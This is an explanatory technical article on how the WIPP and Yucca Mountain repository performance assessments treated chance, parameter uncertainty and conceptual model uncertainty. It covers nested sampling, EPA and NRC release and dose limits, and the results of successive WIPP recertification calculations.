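# Conceptual model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty in probabilistic performance assessment

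## What does a repository performance assessment calculate, and what can it be uncertain about?

A performance assessment calculates what could happen to a radioactive waste repository, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and how uncertain those estimates are. A repository is a set of rooms or tunnels deep in rock where an operator places waste and eventually seals it in, expecting that nobody will look after it forever. Regulators can't watch a site for ten thousand years before deciding whether to open it, so in the United States they rely heavily on these calculations. Two American projects produced the best-known examples, for a repository that now operates and another that never opened.

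The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is 655 meters underground in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste from the defense programs of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is clothing, tools and debris contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Congress kept the plant outside the licensing system of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and later ended DOE's self-regulation by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversight of the radioactive waste (Howard, Crawford and colleagues, *Regulatory Basis for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Performance*). New Mexico regulates the hazardous chemicals in the same waste through a state permit. EPA certified the plant in 1998 and must recertify it periodically until it closes. The fourth and latest recertification was on May 3, 2022, and the deadline for DOE's next application is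 November 26, 2026 (EPA, *WIPP Certification and Recertification*). According to DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal* (2026), waste filled about 46 percent of the volume Congress allows by March 2026, and disposal would continue until about 2083. The plant was still putting shipments from Idaho underground in December 2026 (Rio Grande Sun, *Feds Tout Nuke Waste From Idaho to WIPP*, 2026).

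Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada, was meant mainly for spent fuel from commercial reactors, which is far more radioactive. *The Yucca Mountain Performance Assessment and Treatment of Uncertainty* (MacKinnon, 2007) gives the planned load as 70,000 metric tons of heavy metal, of which 63,000 is commercial spent fuel and the rest is DOE and naval fuel and high-level waste. The NRC is the licensing authority here. Federal law still designates the site and DOE's application remains on file, but the licensing proceeding is suspended and the NRC has not authorized construction, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*. The Trump administration is looking at other places, and *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as uncompleted and abandoned. Commercial reactors have produced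 about 90,000 metric tons of used fuel since 1950, according to a DOE figure in Utah Public Radio's *These scientists are trying to reuse nuclear fuel to reduce waste* (2026), which is already more than the plan allotted for commercial fuel.

### Four questions

Both projects organized their assessments around the same four questions. Helton, in *Mathematical and Numerical Approaches in Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal*, states them for WIPP: what can happen, how likely is it, what would the consequences be, and how much confidence is there in the answers to the first three questions?

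Analysts answer "what can happen?" by listing many possibilities and then eliminating some of them. For the 1996 WIPP assessment, they started from a catalog of features, events and processes that the Swedish nuclear regulator had compiled, and added items specific to the site. They then dropped items that the regulations excluded, that were too improbable, or that would have had too little effect. Exploratory drilling for natural resources was the only possible disruption left after this screening. The assessment also included potash mining because the regulations required it.

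Analysts next assign probabilities to mining and drilling. Under EPA guidance, they treat mining as a random event with an average rate of one in 10,000 years, so the chance that it happens at least once in a 10,000-year period is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. Drilling takes more work because they need probabilities for each borehole's time, location, depth and plugging method.

Physical models calculate the consequences, and the regulator determines the form of the final result. At WIPP, the result is the total radioactivity that reaches the accessible environment (roughly, the surface and any rock outside the site boundary) over 10,000 years. EPA's rule requires a chance of less than one in 10 that the release exceeds a set limit, and less than one in 1,000 that it exceeds ten times that limit. In its assessment for the latest recertification, DOE found no release from an undisturbed repository.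 With drilling included, average releases were slightly higher than in the 2014 assessment but within the limits. At Yucca Mountain, the result is the annual radiation dose to a hypothetical person living near the site, with the compliance point 18 kilometers away.

The WIPP rule, which Howard and colleagues reproduce, requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. According to the rule, nobody can prove, in the ordinary sense, how a repository will behave over so long a period. This acknowledgment obliges analysts to say what they are unsure of but leaves open how they should say it.

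### From rock to number

Water moving through rock is a good example for tracing where uncertainty enters an assessment. MacKinnon calls water the primary means by which radioactive elements could leave Yucca Mountain, and one of the release routes Helton lists for WIPP runs through the Culebra, a water-bearing layer above the salt.

A performance assessment starts with a conceptual model, the set of assumptions about which processes operate in a system and how they connect. Modelers make these assumptions before choosing equations or numbers. For example, water might flow slowly through the pores of the whole rock, or along cracks without entering the blocks between them, or along cracks while dissolved material seeps sideways into still water in the pores. Each of these possibilities can be described in a plain sentence without any quantities.

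Suppose the analysts settle on pores. Equations now follow, though they too involve choices. Darcy's law, the standard description of slow flow through a porous material, makes the flow of water per unit area equal to *K* × *i*, where *K* is the rock's hydraulic conductivity (how easily it lets water through) and *i* is the slope that drives the water. Only the pores carry water, so the water itself moves faster than that, at *K i* / φ, where φ is the fraction of the rock that is pore space. Many radioactive elements also stick to minerals on the way. If the analysts assume that the amount stuck is proportional to the amount dissolved, then a coefficient *K*d measures the stickiness, and an element needs a time

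*t* = *L* (φ + ρ *K*d) / (*K i*)

to travel a distance *L* through rock of density ρ.

Real sites vary from place to place, so analysts don't solve the equations along a single line. The WIPP analysts used a program called SECOFL2D to compute the flow field in the Culebra and another, SECOTP2D, to compute how that flow carries the radioactive elements. Helton distinguishes the equations, the numerical procedure that approximates them (by dividing the rock into cells, for instance), and the computer program that carries out the procedure. A poor approximation or a programming error can make the result wrong even when the equations are right. MacKinnon calls this numerical uncertainty and assigns it to testing and quality assurance. Using a two-dimensional program is convenient, but it also adds a structural assumption about the rock, that the layer can be treated as a sheet.

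Parameters are the numbers put into a model's equations once the structural choice has fixed the form of those equations. *K*, *i*, φ, ρ and *K*d are all parameters. In a working assessment, each parameter has a name and an approved value or range. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for the CRA-2026 Performance Assessment* (2025) recommends values for chemistry inputs with labels like CONCMIN and PROPMIC.

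Some round figures, which belong to neither site, illustrate how much the assumptions matter. If *K* is 10 meters a year, the slope 0.005, the pore fraction 0.15 and the distance 3 kilometers, water takes 9,000 years to make the trip. An element with a *K*d of 1 milliliter per gram, in rock of density 2.3 grams per cubic centimeter, takes about 147,000 years, so it arrives long after a 10,000-year assessment has ended. If the conceptual model instead has all the water flowing through cracks that occupy a thousandth of the rock, with nothing for the element to stick to, the element makes the trip in 60 years.

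### Chance, ignorance and the doubt about models

Analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in performance assessments. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty about chance events. For example, nobody knows when a crew will next drill at WIPP, and studying the salt would not reveal it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about something analysts assume is fixed. MacKinnon's example is the stickiness coefficient, *K*d, whose range better measurements would narrow. The WIPP papers often use "stochastic" for aleatory and "subjective" for epistemic, and they give each kind its own probability space to keep them separate.

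Uncertainty about one event can come from both chance and limited knowledge. Drilling crews arrive by chance, but their average arrival rate is a fixed quantity that analysts may not know well. MacKinnon therefore separates the uncertain inputs that describe chance events from those used to calculate a dose.

Brendler and Pospiech (2025), in *Numerical uncertainty identification, classification and quantification in radioactive waste management*, take an older classification from reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It distinguishes scenario uncertainty (what will happen to the site, such as an ice age or a borehole), model uncertainty (whether the models represent the processes properly) and parameter uncertainty (what the numbers are). This classification sorts uncertainties by where they enter the calculation, whereas the aleatory–epistemic division sorts them by origin.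 Scenario uncertainty therefore includes both the date of the next borehole, which is a matter of chance, and whether the list of possible events is complete, which is a matter of ignorance.

In *Preliminary assessment of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty on site performance*, Gallegos further divides model uncertainty into uncertainty about the conceptual model, uncertainty about the mathematics, and uncertainty introduced by the computer code. These roughly follow the order of the steps from the rock to the calculated result.

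Doubt about the conceptual model is epistemic rather than aleatory. Whether water at a given site runs through cracks or pores is a fact about the rock that more boreholes and tracer tests could in principle reveal. Doubt about *K*d is also epistemic, so an assessment that puts probability distributions on its parameters can easily be mistaken for one that has dealt with epistemic uncertainty in general.

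The invented site shows why that does not follow. Suppose the analysts admit that they hardly know *K*d and sample it from 0.1 to 10 milliliters per gram. The travel times then range from about 23,000 years to 1.4 million. No sample arrives within 10,000 years, so the distribution does not include the 60-year trip. Also letting the pore fraction go as low as a thousandth only cuts the shortest time to about 14,000 years, because the equation still lets the element stick to the whole mass of the rock. Setting *K*d to zero as well would give the 60-year trip, but that amounts to saying that the minerals do not hold the element, which laboratory tests on the same rock may contradict. The cracks-only picture is a rival model, meaning another conceptual model of the same system that fits the available evidence (US regulators say "alternative conceptual model"). In this example, no credible setting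 of the pore model's parameters reproduces it.

Helton uses the word "parameter" broadly enough to include a label that selects a model, so an analyst can mathematically treat the choice of model as another uncertain parameter. The analyst can add a variable that equals 1 for the pore model and 2 for the crack model, and sample it along with everything else. But this variable can only select models that somebody has built, and somebody has to assign a probability to each one.

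Regulators have disagreed about whether that last step makes sense, even within a single document. In *European Pilot Study on The Regulatory Review of the Safety Case*, Vigfusson, Maudoux and colleagues (2007) write that conceptual uncertainties arising from a poor understanding of processes cannot be quantified. A few pages later they allow that a probability can express a degree of belief in a model assumption. The two statements may be compatible if the first is about measured frequencies and the second about opinion, but they give an analyst little guidance.

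Gallegos complained that most work on uncertainty had dealt with data and parameters, and that no systematic approach to conceptual models existed. Brendler and Pospiech, drawing on a questionnaire to 14 European organizations, still exclude uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right model. They state this limit openly, and it is reasonable for a review of numerical uncertainty, but it is harder to justify in an assessment meant to support a decision to open a repository.

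### The assessment as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a repository, the system is the waste, its engineered barriers and the surrounding rock, and the setting includes a distant future in which nobody maintains the repository.

A performance assessment is usually the most prominent evidence for a repository's safety, but Vigfusson and colleagues describe calculated releases and their consequences as one argument among several, though typically the only one that a regulator can check against a numerical limit. They regard calculated doses and risks as broadly conservative indicators, and they want the case to rest on several lines of evidence because many of the uncertainties are hard to quantify reliably. The WIPP rules take a somewhat similar approach. Howard and colleagues explain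 that EPA supplemented the release limits with six "assurance requirements", including monitoring after disposal, a combination of engineered and natural barriers, and the feasibility of removing the waste for a reasonable period. These are meant to add confidence that the site will meet the release limits, and an operator cannot skip them by calculating lower releases.

Developers can also address doubts about models in the wider argument. Vigfusson and colleagues say that if analysts leave an uncertainty out of the probabilistic calculation because they cannot honestly quantify it, it remains a reservation about the result. They recommend that developers keep a register of significant uncertainties and ask whether each one matters and whether it can be avoided, reduced or quantified. A developer who considers an uncertainty unimportant must record why.

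## How did the WIPP assessment separate chance from lack of knowledge?

The WIPP analysts separated chance from lack of knowledge by nesting one calculation inside another. In the inner calculation, they held every uncertain number fixed and let chance events vary, which produced a curve showing how likely releases of each size are. In the outer calculation, they changed the uncertain numbers and reran the inner one, which produced a family of curves. Each curve describes chance, and the differences between curves describe what the analysts did not know about the numbers. DOE submitted this assessment to EPA in 1996 and kept the same structure in its later assessments.

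### What EPA asked for

The release limits described earlier come from section 191.13 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 191.13), EPA's containment requirement. Each radioactive isotope has its own limit, so analysts need a common scale before they can add releases together. Helton, Anderson and colleagues, in *Conceptual Structure of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, give the formula:

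*R* = Σ (*Q*ᵢ / *L*ᵢ) × (1,000,000 / *C*)

*Q*ᵢ is the number of curies of isotope *i* that escape over 10,000 years, *L*ᵢ is the limit for that isotope, and *C* is the number of curies of transuranic waste in the repository, which was 3.44 million in the 1996 assessment. Because of the last factor, the permitted release grows with the amount of waste. For example, if an isotope had a limit of 100 curies, a release of 344 curies of that isotope and no others would give *R* = 1. The probability that *R* exceeds 1 must be below 0.1, and the probability that it exceeds 10 must be below 0.001.

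A companion rule, 40 CFR 194.34, requires DOE to present the results as complementary cumulative distribution functions (CCDFs), curves that give the probability that a release exceeds each possible size. DOE must document a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter, draw random samples from the entire range of those distributions, and display the full range of curves that result. It must generate enough curves that, at releases of 1 and 10, the highest has at least a 95 percent chance of lying above the 99th percentile of all the curves it could have generated. It must also show, with at least 95 percent statistical confidence, that the mean of the curves meets the containment requirement.

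### Futures

Helton and colleagues describe the assessment in terms of three mathematical objects. A probability space covers the possible futures of the site, where a future is one complete sequence of chance events over the 10,000 years. A function, built from linked computer models, converts a future into a release. Another probability space covers the uncertain inputs to those models. (A probability space is a set of possibilities together with a rule that assigns probabilities to groups of them.)

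In practice, a future is a list that records, for each borehole, the time and place of drilling, whether the drill enters the excavated rooms or the salt between them, whether it then hits pressurized brine in the Castile Formation underneath, how the crew plugs the hole, and what kind of waste the drill meets. The list also gives the date of potash mining. It contains nothing else because the screening removed every other possibility, although the mathematics would allow more entries. Helton, Davis and Johnson, in *Characterization of Stochastic Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, note that analysts could add climate change if they thought it important enough.

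The assessment treats drilling as a Poisson process, meaning that boreholes occur at a known average rate and one borehole does not change the probability of the next. The base rate is 46.8 boreholes per square kilometer per 10,000 years. The berm that marks the repository on the surface encloses 0.6285 square kilometers, so the rate inside it is 0.00294 a year, or one borehole every 340 years. The assessment assumes that active control of the site prevents all drilling for the first 100 years, and that passive controls such as the berm then cut the rate a hundredfold until year 700. An average future therefore contains about 27 boreholes. The excavated area is 21 percent of the area inside the berm, so five or six of them reach the rooms.

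The assessment also models mining as a Poisson process, with the same protected periods as drilling. At the full rate of 10⁻⁴ a year throughout, the expected number of events would be 1 and the chance of at least one would be the 63 percent given earlier. The protected periods lower these to 0.93 and about 61 percent. Mining can happen only once in a future, because the rule assumes that miners extract all the economically viable potash at once.

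The other entries need only fixed probabilities. A borehole has an 8 percent chance of hitting pressurized brine. The crew seals it with one continuous plug in 2 percent of cases, two separate plugs in 68 percent and three in 30 percent. If the hole enters the rooms, it has an 88 percent chance of hitting waste that workers can handle without heavy shielding. Drums of this waste are stacked three high, so the drill passes through three of the 569 waste streams in that category.

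To generate a future, a program draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1. It then solves *r* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*) for *t*, the waiting time until the next borehole, where λ is the drilling rate. At the full rate, a draw of 0.5 gives a wait of 236 years. The program repeats this until it passes year 10,000, then draws the remaining properties of each borehole and the mining date.

### From a future to a release

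The function that converts a future into a release adds up the radioactivity that could escape by seven routes. Three operate during drilling. The drill bit cuts through waste and the drilling fluid erodes more from the sides of the hole (cuttings and cavings), escaping gas can carry loose waste up the hole (spallings), and contaminated brine can flow up it (direct brine release). The other four are slower: brine can move sideways through thin anhydrite layers in the salt, into the Dewey Lake Red Beds nearer the surface, up an old plugged borehole to the surface, or into the Culebra and along it to the site boundary.

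Each route has its own model, but some models use results from others. A program named BRAGFLO computes how gas and brine move in and around the repository. The spallings model uses the pressures BRAGFLO computes, and the direct brine model uses results from both. An error in BRAGFLO would therefore affect the results for several routes.

These programs were too slow to run for every future, so the analysts ran BRAGFLO for six histories: an undisturbed repository, a single borehole that hits brine in year 350 or in year 1,000, a single borehole that misses the brine in either of those years, and a pair of boreholes in years 800 and 2,000. They ran the cuttings and spallings program for 52 cases. They used these results to construct releases for all the other futures. In the BRAGFLO runs, the borehole always goes through the middle of the lower end of the repository, whatever location the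 future specifies. Helton counts the construction of releases among the assessment's numerical approximations, separate from the approximation that random sampling introduces.

### One curve from 10,000 futures

Write *x* for a future and *u* for one complete set of values for the uncertain inputs. In simplified notation, Helton's formula for a CCDF is

Prob(release > *R* | *u*) = ∫ *I*[*f*(*x*, *u*) > *R*] *p*(*x* | *u*) d*x*

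The left side is the probability that the release exceeds *R*, given the inputs *u*. On the right, *f*(*x*, *u*) is the release that the linked models calculate for future *x* with inputs *u*. The indicator *I* equals 1 if that release exceeds *R* and 0 otherwise. The density *p*(*x* | *u*) describes how probable the futures around *x* are, and the integral covers every possible future. Calculating this probability for all values of *R* gives one curve.

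The analysts could not solve the integral exactly with models this complicated, so they drew 10,000 futures at random and counted how many exceeded each release value. If 800 of them release more than 1, the curve has a height of 0.08 at *R* = 1 and meets that half of the requirement. At *R* = 10, the curve passes only if fewer than 10 of the 10,000 futures exceed the value. A count that small varies by chance, and if the true probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would often be anywhere from 7 to 13. This variation would make it hard to judge a site close to the limit, but the WIPP curves were far from it.

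### Three hundred curves from the uncertain inputs

In the outer calculation, the analysts used 300 sets of values for 57 uncertain variables and drew 10,000 new futures for each set, or 3 million in all. Helton, Martell and Tierney explain in *Characterization of Subjective Uncertainty in the 1996 Performance Assessment* that the distribution for each variable expresses a degree of belief about where the appropriate value lies. That belief is conditional on the models the project selected, including how finely they divide space and time.

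The analysts chose the 300 sets by Latin hypercube sampling. For a sample of 100, this method divides the range of each variable into 100 intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each interval. It then randomly combines the values of the different variables into 100 sets, using each value once. With simple random sampling, 100 draws could include very few high values of a variable such as rock permeability. A Latin hypercube sample always includes one value from every interval, including the highest.

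Some of the variables are related, and shuffling their values at random would ignore this. The analysts believed that high compressibility in the salt goes with low permeability, so they paired the values to give those two variables a rank correlation of −0.99. They did the same for the anhydrite layers, and used a weaker correlation of −0.75 for the brine pockets. They kept all other correlations near zero.

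The inner and outer calculations use different methods. The inner calculation requires a large random sample because the release limits depend on events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Such a sample became practical once the analysts had found a way to construct releases with little computation. In the outer calculation, every new set of inputs means running the slow models again. Helton and colleagues argue that a 90th or 95th percentile is usually enough there, since the purpose is to show where the result probably lies.

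EPA's rule on the highest curve determines how many sets the outer calculation needs. At a given release, any one curve has a 99 percent chance of lying below the 99th percentile. If the curves are independent, all *n* of them lie below it with probability 0.99ⁿ, so at least one lies above it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The rule therefore requires

1 − 0.99ⁿ > 0.95

which means 0.99ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. Helton and colleagues give the minimum as 298, and EPA accepted that number, according to the Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014). Strictly the inequality needs 299, because 298 curves give a probability of 0.94996. This made no difference, since the project ran 300.

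The assumption of independence is a little harder to justify, because the members of a Latin hypercube sample are not independent of one another. EPA still judged the calculation appropriate because Latin hypercube sampling covers the parameter ranges better than simple random sampling does.

DOE generated the 300 sets as three samples of 100 to check the stability of the results. Each sample has its own mean curve, and the differences between the three curves show how much the mean depends on which values happened to be sampled. The analysts averaged the three means, calculated a standard error, and multiplied it by 4.303 (the value from Student's *t*-distribution for three samples) to get a 95 percent confidence interval around the overall mean.

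This is the confidence that EPA's rule requires. It concerns only the error that comes from using a limited number of samples, so more samples would shrink the interval even if nobody had learned anything new about the salt. The rule does not require that 95 percent of the curves pass.

Averaging the curves also loses some of the information gained by the separation. A mean curve showing a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit could come from 300 curves that all show 5 percent, or from 15 curves that show a release above the limit is certain and 285 that show it is impossible. Both cases pass, but in the second the site is either safe or sure to fail, and research on the uncertain inputs might reveal which. Readers need to see the whole family of curves to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for EPA's insistence that DOE display the full range.

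### How 1,500 parameters became 57 variables

The 1996 models needed more than 1,500 parameters. Some only control the computer programs, such as the size of a time step. The other 1,470 describe the site, the waste or the processes at work, and Helton and colleagues divide them according to where their values came from:

| Basis for the value or distribution | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Site-specific field or laboratory experiments | 409 |
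| The inventory of WIPP waste | 89 |
| Handbooks and scientific literature, mostly physical constants | 256 |
| Professional judgment of project investigators | 716 |

Judgment thus supplied almost half of the values. The project relied on judgment for any parameter with fewer than three relevant measurements, so some of these parameters had one or two. For most of these parameters, few investigators felt confident enough to name a standard statistical distribution, so the project built a piecewise-linear curve instead.

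The analysts chose the 57 sampled variables from this larger set for their importance in earlier assessments, their expected importance in this one, and general interest. The schedule also influenced the choice. When the slow calculations had to begin, the analysts had fully specified only the 31 variables that BRAGFLO uses. They generated samples with 75 places, filled the other 44 with placeholders, and limited how many places each group of investigators could claim. The groups claimed 26. Since 18 places were left over, the overall limit probably excluded few variables that anyone considered important, though a particular group may have wanted more than its share.

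A variable outside the 57 has no influence on the spread of the curves, however uncertain it is. The analysts had some evidence for their choice of variables, because earlier assessments had tested which inputs changed the results most. But those assessments used earlier versions of largely the same models, so a parameter that mattered little in them could still matter in a different model.

Helton and colleagues report that, in their experience, analysts who are unsure tend to choose values that make the site look worse, contrary to the worry that project staff might choose flattering ones. They ran the assessment, so their testimony is not independent, but they also explain why pessimism is no safe substitute for an honest distribution. *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Anderson and colleagues, gives the example of borehole permeability, for which no single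 value is pessimistic for every release route. A high value increases the flow of radioactive elements from the repository to the Culebra but decreases spallings and direct brine releases.

### How the curves compared with the limit

All 300 curves lay well below EPA's limit. Releases came only through three drilling routes, which were cuttings and cavings, spallings, and direct brine releases, and cuttings dominated. In a few of the 300 sets of inputs, more radioactivity entered the Culebra than came up through the three drilling routes together, but the calculated flow did not carry it to the site boundary. The three samples of 100 sets gave nearly the same mean and percentile curves.

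The analysts also examined which of the 57 variables accounted for the differences between the curves, and two stood out. One is the waste's resistance to erosion by drilling fluid, since weaker waste leads to larger releases. The other is a flag for gas generation by microbes, which is more like a choice between models than a measurement. Separating chance from lack of knowledge in this way helps a project identify which research could narrow the range.

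EPA found inconsistencies in some of the parameter values and distributions used for these 1996 curves and required DOE to repeat the calculation as a "verification test". It based its May 1998 certification decision on the repeat. On the mean curve from that test, the release with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded was 0.124, against a limit of 1, and the release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded was 0.382, against a limit of 10.

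### The drilling and mining rates

None of the 57 sampled variables affected the probabilities of the futures, so *p*(*x* | *u*) in the CCDF formula was in effect *p*(*x*). All 300 curves used the same drilling and mining rates. EPA had given DOE specific guidance on how to determine both rates. Helton and colleagues state that the assessment leaves out uncertainty in these rates and that its results are conditional on the values EPA specified.

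This is a sizable omission because almost everything that leaves the repository in these calculations leaves through a borehole. Under the analysts' own definitions, an imperfectly known average drilling rate is an uncertain input. If they had sampled it, each curve would have had its own rate, and the curves would presumably have spread further apart.

The mathematics allows the analysts to treat properties of the futures as uncertain. In the verification test they did so for another property, the chance that a borehole hits pressurized brine, which they had fixed at 8 percent in 1996. This complicates the calculation because the probabilities of the futures then depend on the sampled inputs, so the analysts can no longer simply multiply probabilities from the two spaces.

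There is still a case for fixing the rates. No evidence available today could settle how often people will drill in New Mexico in the year 9000, and a rule spares the applicant and the regulator a dispute they could not resolve. Helton and colleagues also consider EPA's drilling assumption conservative, because it extends the past 100 years' rate of drilling for deep resources in the surrounding Delaware Basin unchanged for 10,000 years. The eightfold gap at the 1-in-10 level gives some reassurance as well. Releases from cuttings grow roughly in proportion to the number of boreholes that reach waste, so doubling the drilling rate would use up only part of that gap.

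However, DOE has already updated the drilling rate that the assessment holds constant. EPA (2017) lists this update, and one to the borehole plugging patterns, among the changes DOE reported in its 2014 application. EPA set the method for calculating the rate, and the result changes as the drilling record grows. Each assessment still treats its current rate as exact for the next 10,000 years, and the family of curves does not show that the previous application used a different one.

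### What later assessments changed

The Department of Energy has kept this method in its later applications but has changed many of the inputs. The 2004, 2009 and 2014 assessments all use 10,000 futures for each curve and three Latin hypercube samples of 100. The department modified 15 parameters and added 90 for the 2009 application, then modified 105 and added 100 for 2014. The recalculated 2004 and 2009 assessments each sampled 56 variables. The table gives the releases on the mean curve at the two probabilities that matter for compliance.

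| Assessment | Release with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded (limit 1) | Release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded (limit 10) | Upper 95% confidence limit on the 1-in-1,000 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification test for the 1998 certification | 0.124 | 0.382 | 0.436 |
| 2004 application | 0.096 | 0.507 | 0.552 |
| 2004, recalculated | 0.088 | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| 2009 application | 0.100 | 0.720 | 0.920 |
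| 2009, recalculated | 0.090 | 1.100 | 1.770 |
| 2014 application | 0.037 | 0.261 | 0.384 |

EPA required a corrected calculation of the 2004 assessment after DOE and EPA found errors. For two of the three samples, the analysts had fed the wrong files into a program, so some input values appeared several times. This undermined the confidence interval, which depends on the three samples being independent. The analysts had also run the new spallings model for only 50 sets of inputs when each sample needed 100, which may have narrowed the range of releases. In the corrected calculation, the mean release at the 1-in-1,000 level rose by about a fifth but remained far below the limit.

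In the recalculated 2009 assessment, one curve out of 300 crossed the limit at the 1-in-10 level. Direct brine releases dominated that curve. Changes in the waste inventory had raised the solubility of the radioactive elements, so the brine carried more of them. The analysts also traced part of the excess to the way two programs were linked. One program calculated how much radioactivity dissolves in a given volume of brine, but the other could release more brine than that volume, which led to an overestimate. This fault was in the models, and no distribution over the sampled inputs represented it.

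EPA concluded that the stray curve did not affect compliance, which depends on the mean, but the curve did affect the mean. At the 1-in-1,000 level, the mean release was 1.1 and the 90th percentile was 1.0, so a small number of curves with large releases must have raised the mean. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.37 to 1.77. All of these values are well below the limit of 10.

The 2014 results were the lowest in the table. In its 2022 recertification decision, EPA followed up on areas for improvement it had identified in 2017, including plutonium's oxidation states, which affect how readily it dissolves. In August 2023 EPA changed the schedule so that DOE can apply for recertification five years after EPA last found its application complete, partly to allow more time for experiments that support the assessment. DOE also has to rerun the calculations when it changes the design. According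 to EPA's *WIPP News*, in January 2025 the agency was reviewing performance assessment calculations for replacement waste panels 11 and 12.

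## How did the Yucca Mountain assessment apply the same separation?

Like the WIPP analysts, the Yucca Mountain analysts nested one calculation inside another, but their inner calculation produced a different kind of result, called the expected dose. For each set of uncertain inputs, they averaged the radiation dose over all the chance events that might disturb the repository. This average changes with time, so each set of inputs produces a curve over thousands of years. DOE used the assessment, completed in 2008, to support its license application. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry (2011) give the fullest short account, in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment*.

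### The limits on dose

The EPA wrote the safety standard for the site (40 CFR Part 197), and the NRC turned it into licensing rules (10 CFR Part 63). Both limit the annual dose to a hypothetical neighbor called the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". The limit is 15 millirem (mrem) for the first 10,000 years and 100 mrem after that, for as long as the site's geology stays stable. The assessment takes the stable period to be a million years.

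EPA's original standard covered only the first 10,000 years. A court sent it back in 2004 because Congress had told EPA to follow a National Academy of Sciences study, which recommended regulating for the whole period of geologic stability. The agencies then proposed a limit of 350 mrem for the period after 10,000 years and applied it to the median of the calculated doses. The final rule lowered the limit to 100 mrem and applied it to the mean. The mean is usually the stricter test, since a few sets of inputs that produce very large doses raise it but hardly move the median. The analysts knew the rule might change and had designed the assessment to calculate both the mean and the median.

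WIPP's rule limits the total release over 10,000 years, scaled to the amount of waste, while the Yucca Mountain rule limits the dose in any one year, regardless of the amount of waste. A slow leak could therefore break the WIPP limit without causing a large annual dose. A barrier that delays a release until after year 10,000 would satisfy the WIPP rule, but at Yucca Mountain the limit for later years would still apply. The NRC's definition of a performance assessment also excludes human intrusion, so the Yucca Mountain calculation leaves out drilling, which causes almost all the calculated releases at WIPP.

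An expected dose contains less information than a WIPP CCDF. An expected dose of 1 mrem could mean a certain dose of 1 mrem or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 mrem, and a CCDF would show which. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (Helton and Sallaberry, 2011) describes expected dose as a reduction of each CCDF to a single number. The rules also did not define expected dose mathematically. *Illustration of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Expected Dose in Performance Assessments* (Helton and Sallaberry, 2007) says this gave analysts useful freedom but also caused much confusion. Different methods of calculating the average produce intermediate curves that look alike but mean different things, and some people misread them or made outright errors.

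### Seven scenario classes

The Yucca Mountain assessment defines a future by how many times each of six kinds of disruption occurs and the details of each occurrence. Analysts group the futures into scenario classes, one for each kind of disruption and a "nominal" class in which none occurs. The waste would sit in metal packages under titanium drip shields, which keep water off the packages. The table shows how the assessment treats each class and which uncertain input most influences its dose.

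| Scenario class | Treatment of chance | Assumed effect | Most influential uncertain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None, since there is only one such future | Packages corrode slowly | How the corrosion rate of the outer layer varies with temperature |
| Early drip shield failure | Each shield has the same small chance of a defect | The package underneath fails completely if water drips on it | Probability of an undetected defect in a shield |
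| Early package failure | Each package has the same small chance of a defect | The package leaks, but the shield above it survives | Probability of an undetected defect in a package |
| Igneous intrusion | Poisson process | Magma destroys every package | Rate of intrusions |
| Igneous eruption | Poisson process | The eruption throws the contents of a few packages into the air | Rate of eruptions |
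| Seismic ground motion | Poisson process, with a curve for the size of the shaking | Damaging shaking harms all packages equally | Stress at which cracks start in the outer layer |
| Seismic fault displacement | Poisson process, with a curve for the size of the movement | Moving rock damages relatively few packages | No single input dominates |

The nominal dose is zero for the first 20,000 years, so all of the calculated dose in the first regulatory period comes from defects, earthquakes and magma.

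### Averaging over chance

Igneous intrusion is the simplest example. MacKinnon illustrates how the project represented chance with the assumption that igneous events form a Poisson process. The average rate of that process is poorly known, so the analysts sampled it from a distribution running from zero to 7.76 × 10⁻⁷ a year. At the highest rate, the chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − exp(−0.00776), or about 0.8 percent, in 10,000 years, and about 54 percent in a million years. Unlike the drilling and mining rates at WIPP, this rate is a sampled input, so uncertainty about it accounts for some of the difference between the curves.

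In the notation used for WIPP, where *x* is a future and *u* a set of values for the uncertain inputs, the expected dose in year *t* is

*D̄*(*t*, *u*) = ∫ *D*(*t*, *x*, *u*) *p*(*x* | *u*) d*x*

*D*(*t*, *x*, *u*) is the dose that the models calculate for that future, and *p*(*x* | *u*) describes how probable futures like it are. For a single rare event, the integral is roughly the chance that the event has happened multiplied by the dose it would cause. For example, an intrusion that has a 0.5 percent chance of having happened and would cause a dose of 1,000 mrem adds about 5 mrem.

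The analysts calculated the extra dose from each scenario class separately and added the results, instead of evaluating the integral over all kinds of disruption at once. Some futures belong to two classes, such as those with both an earthquake and an intrusion, so adding the results assumes that one disruption does not greatly worsen the effects of another. The assumption seems reasonable for that pair, because an intrusion destroys every package whether or not an earthquake has already damaged it.

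The analysts needed shortcuts even within a single class. For ground motion in the first 20,000 years, they ran the full set of models for earthquakes at six dates and for five amounts of damage, or 30 runs for each set of inputs, and interpolated to estimate the dose from all other earthquakes.

For the outer calculation, they drew 300 sets of values for 392 uncertain inputs by Latin hypercube sampling. The regulatory limits apply to the mean of the 300 curves:

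*D̄*(*t*) = (1/300) Σ *D̄*(*t*, *u*ᵢ)

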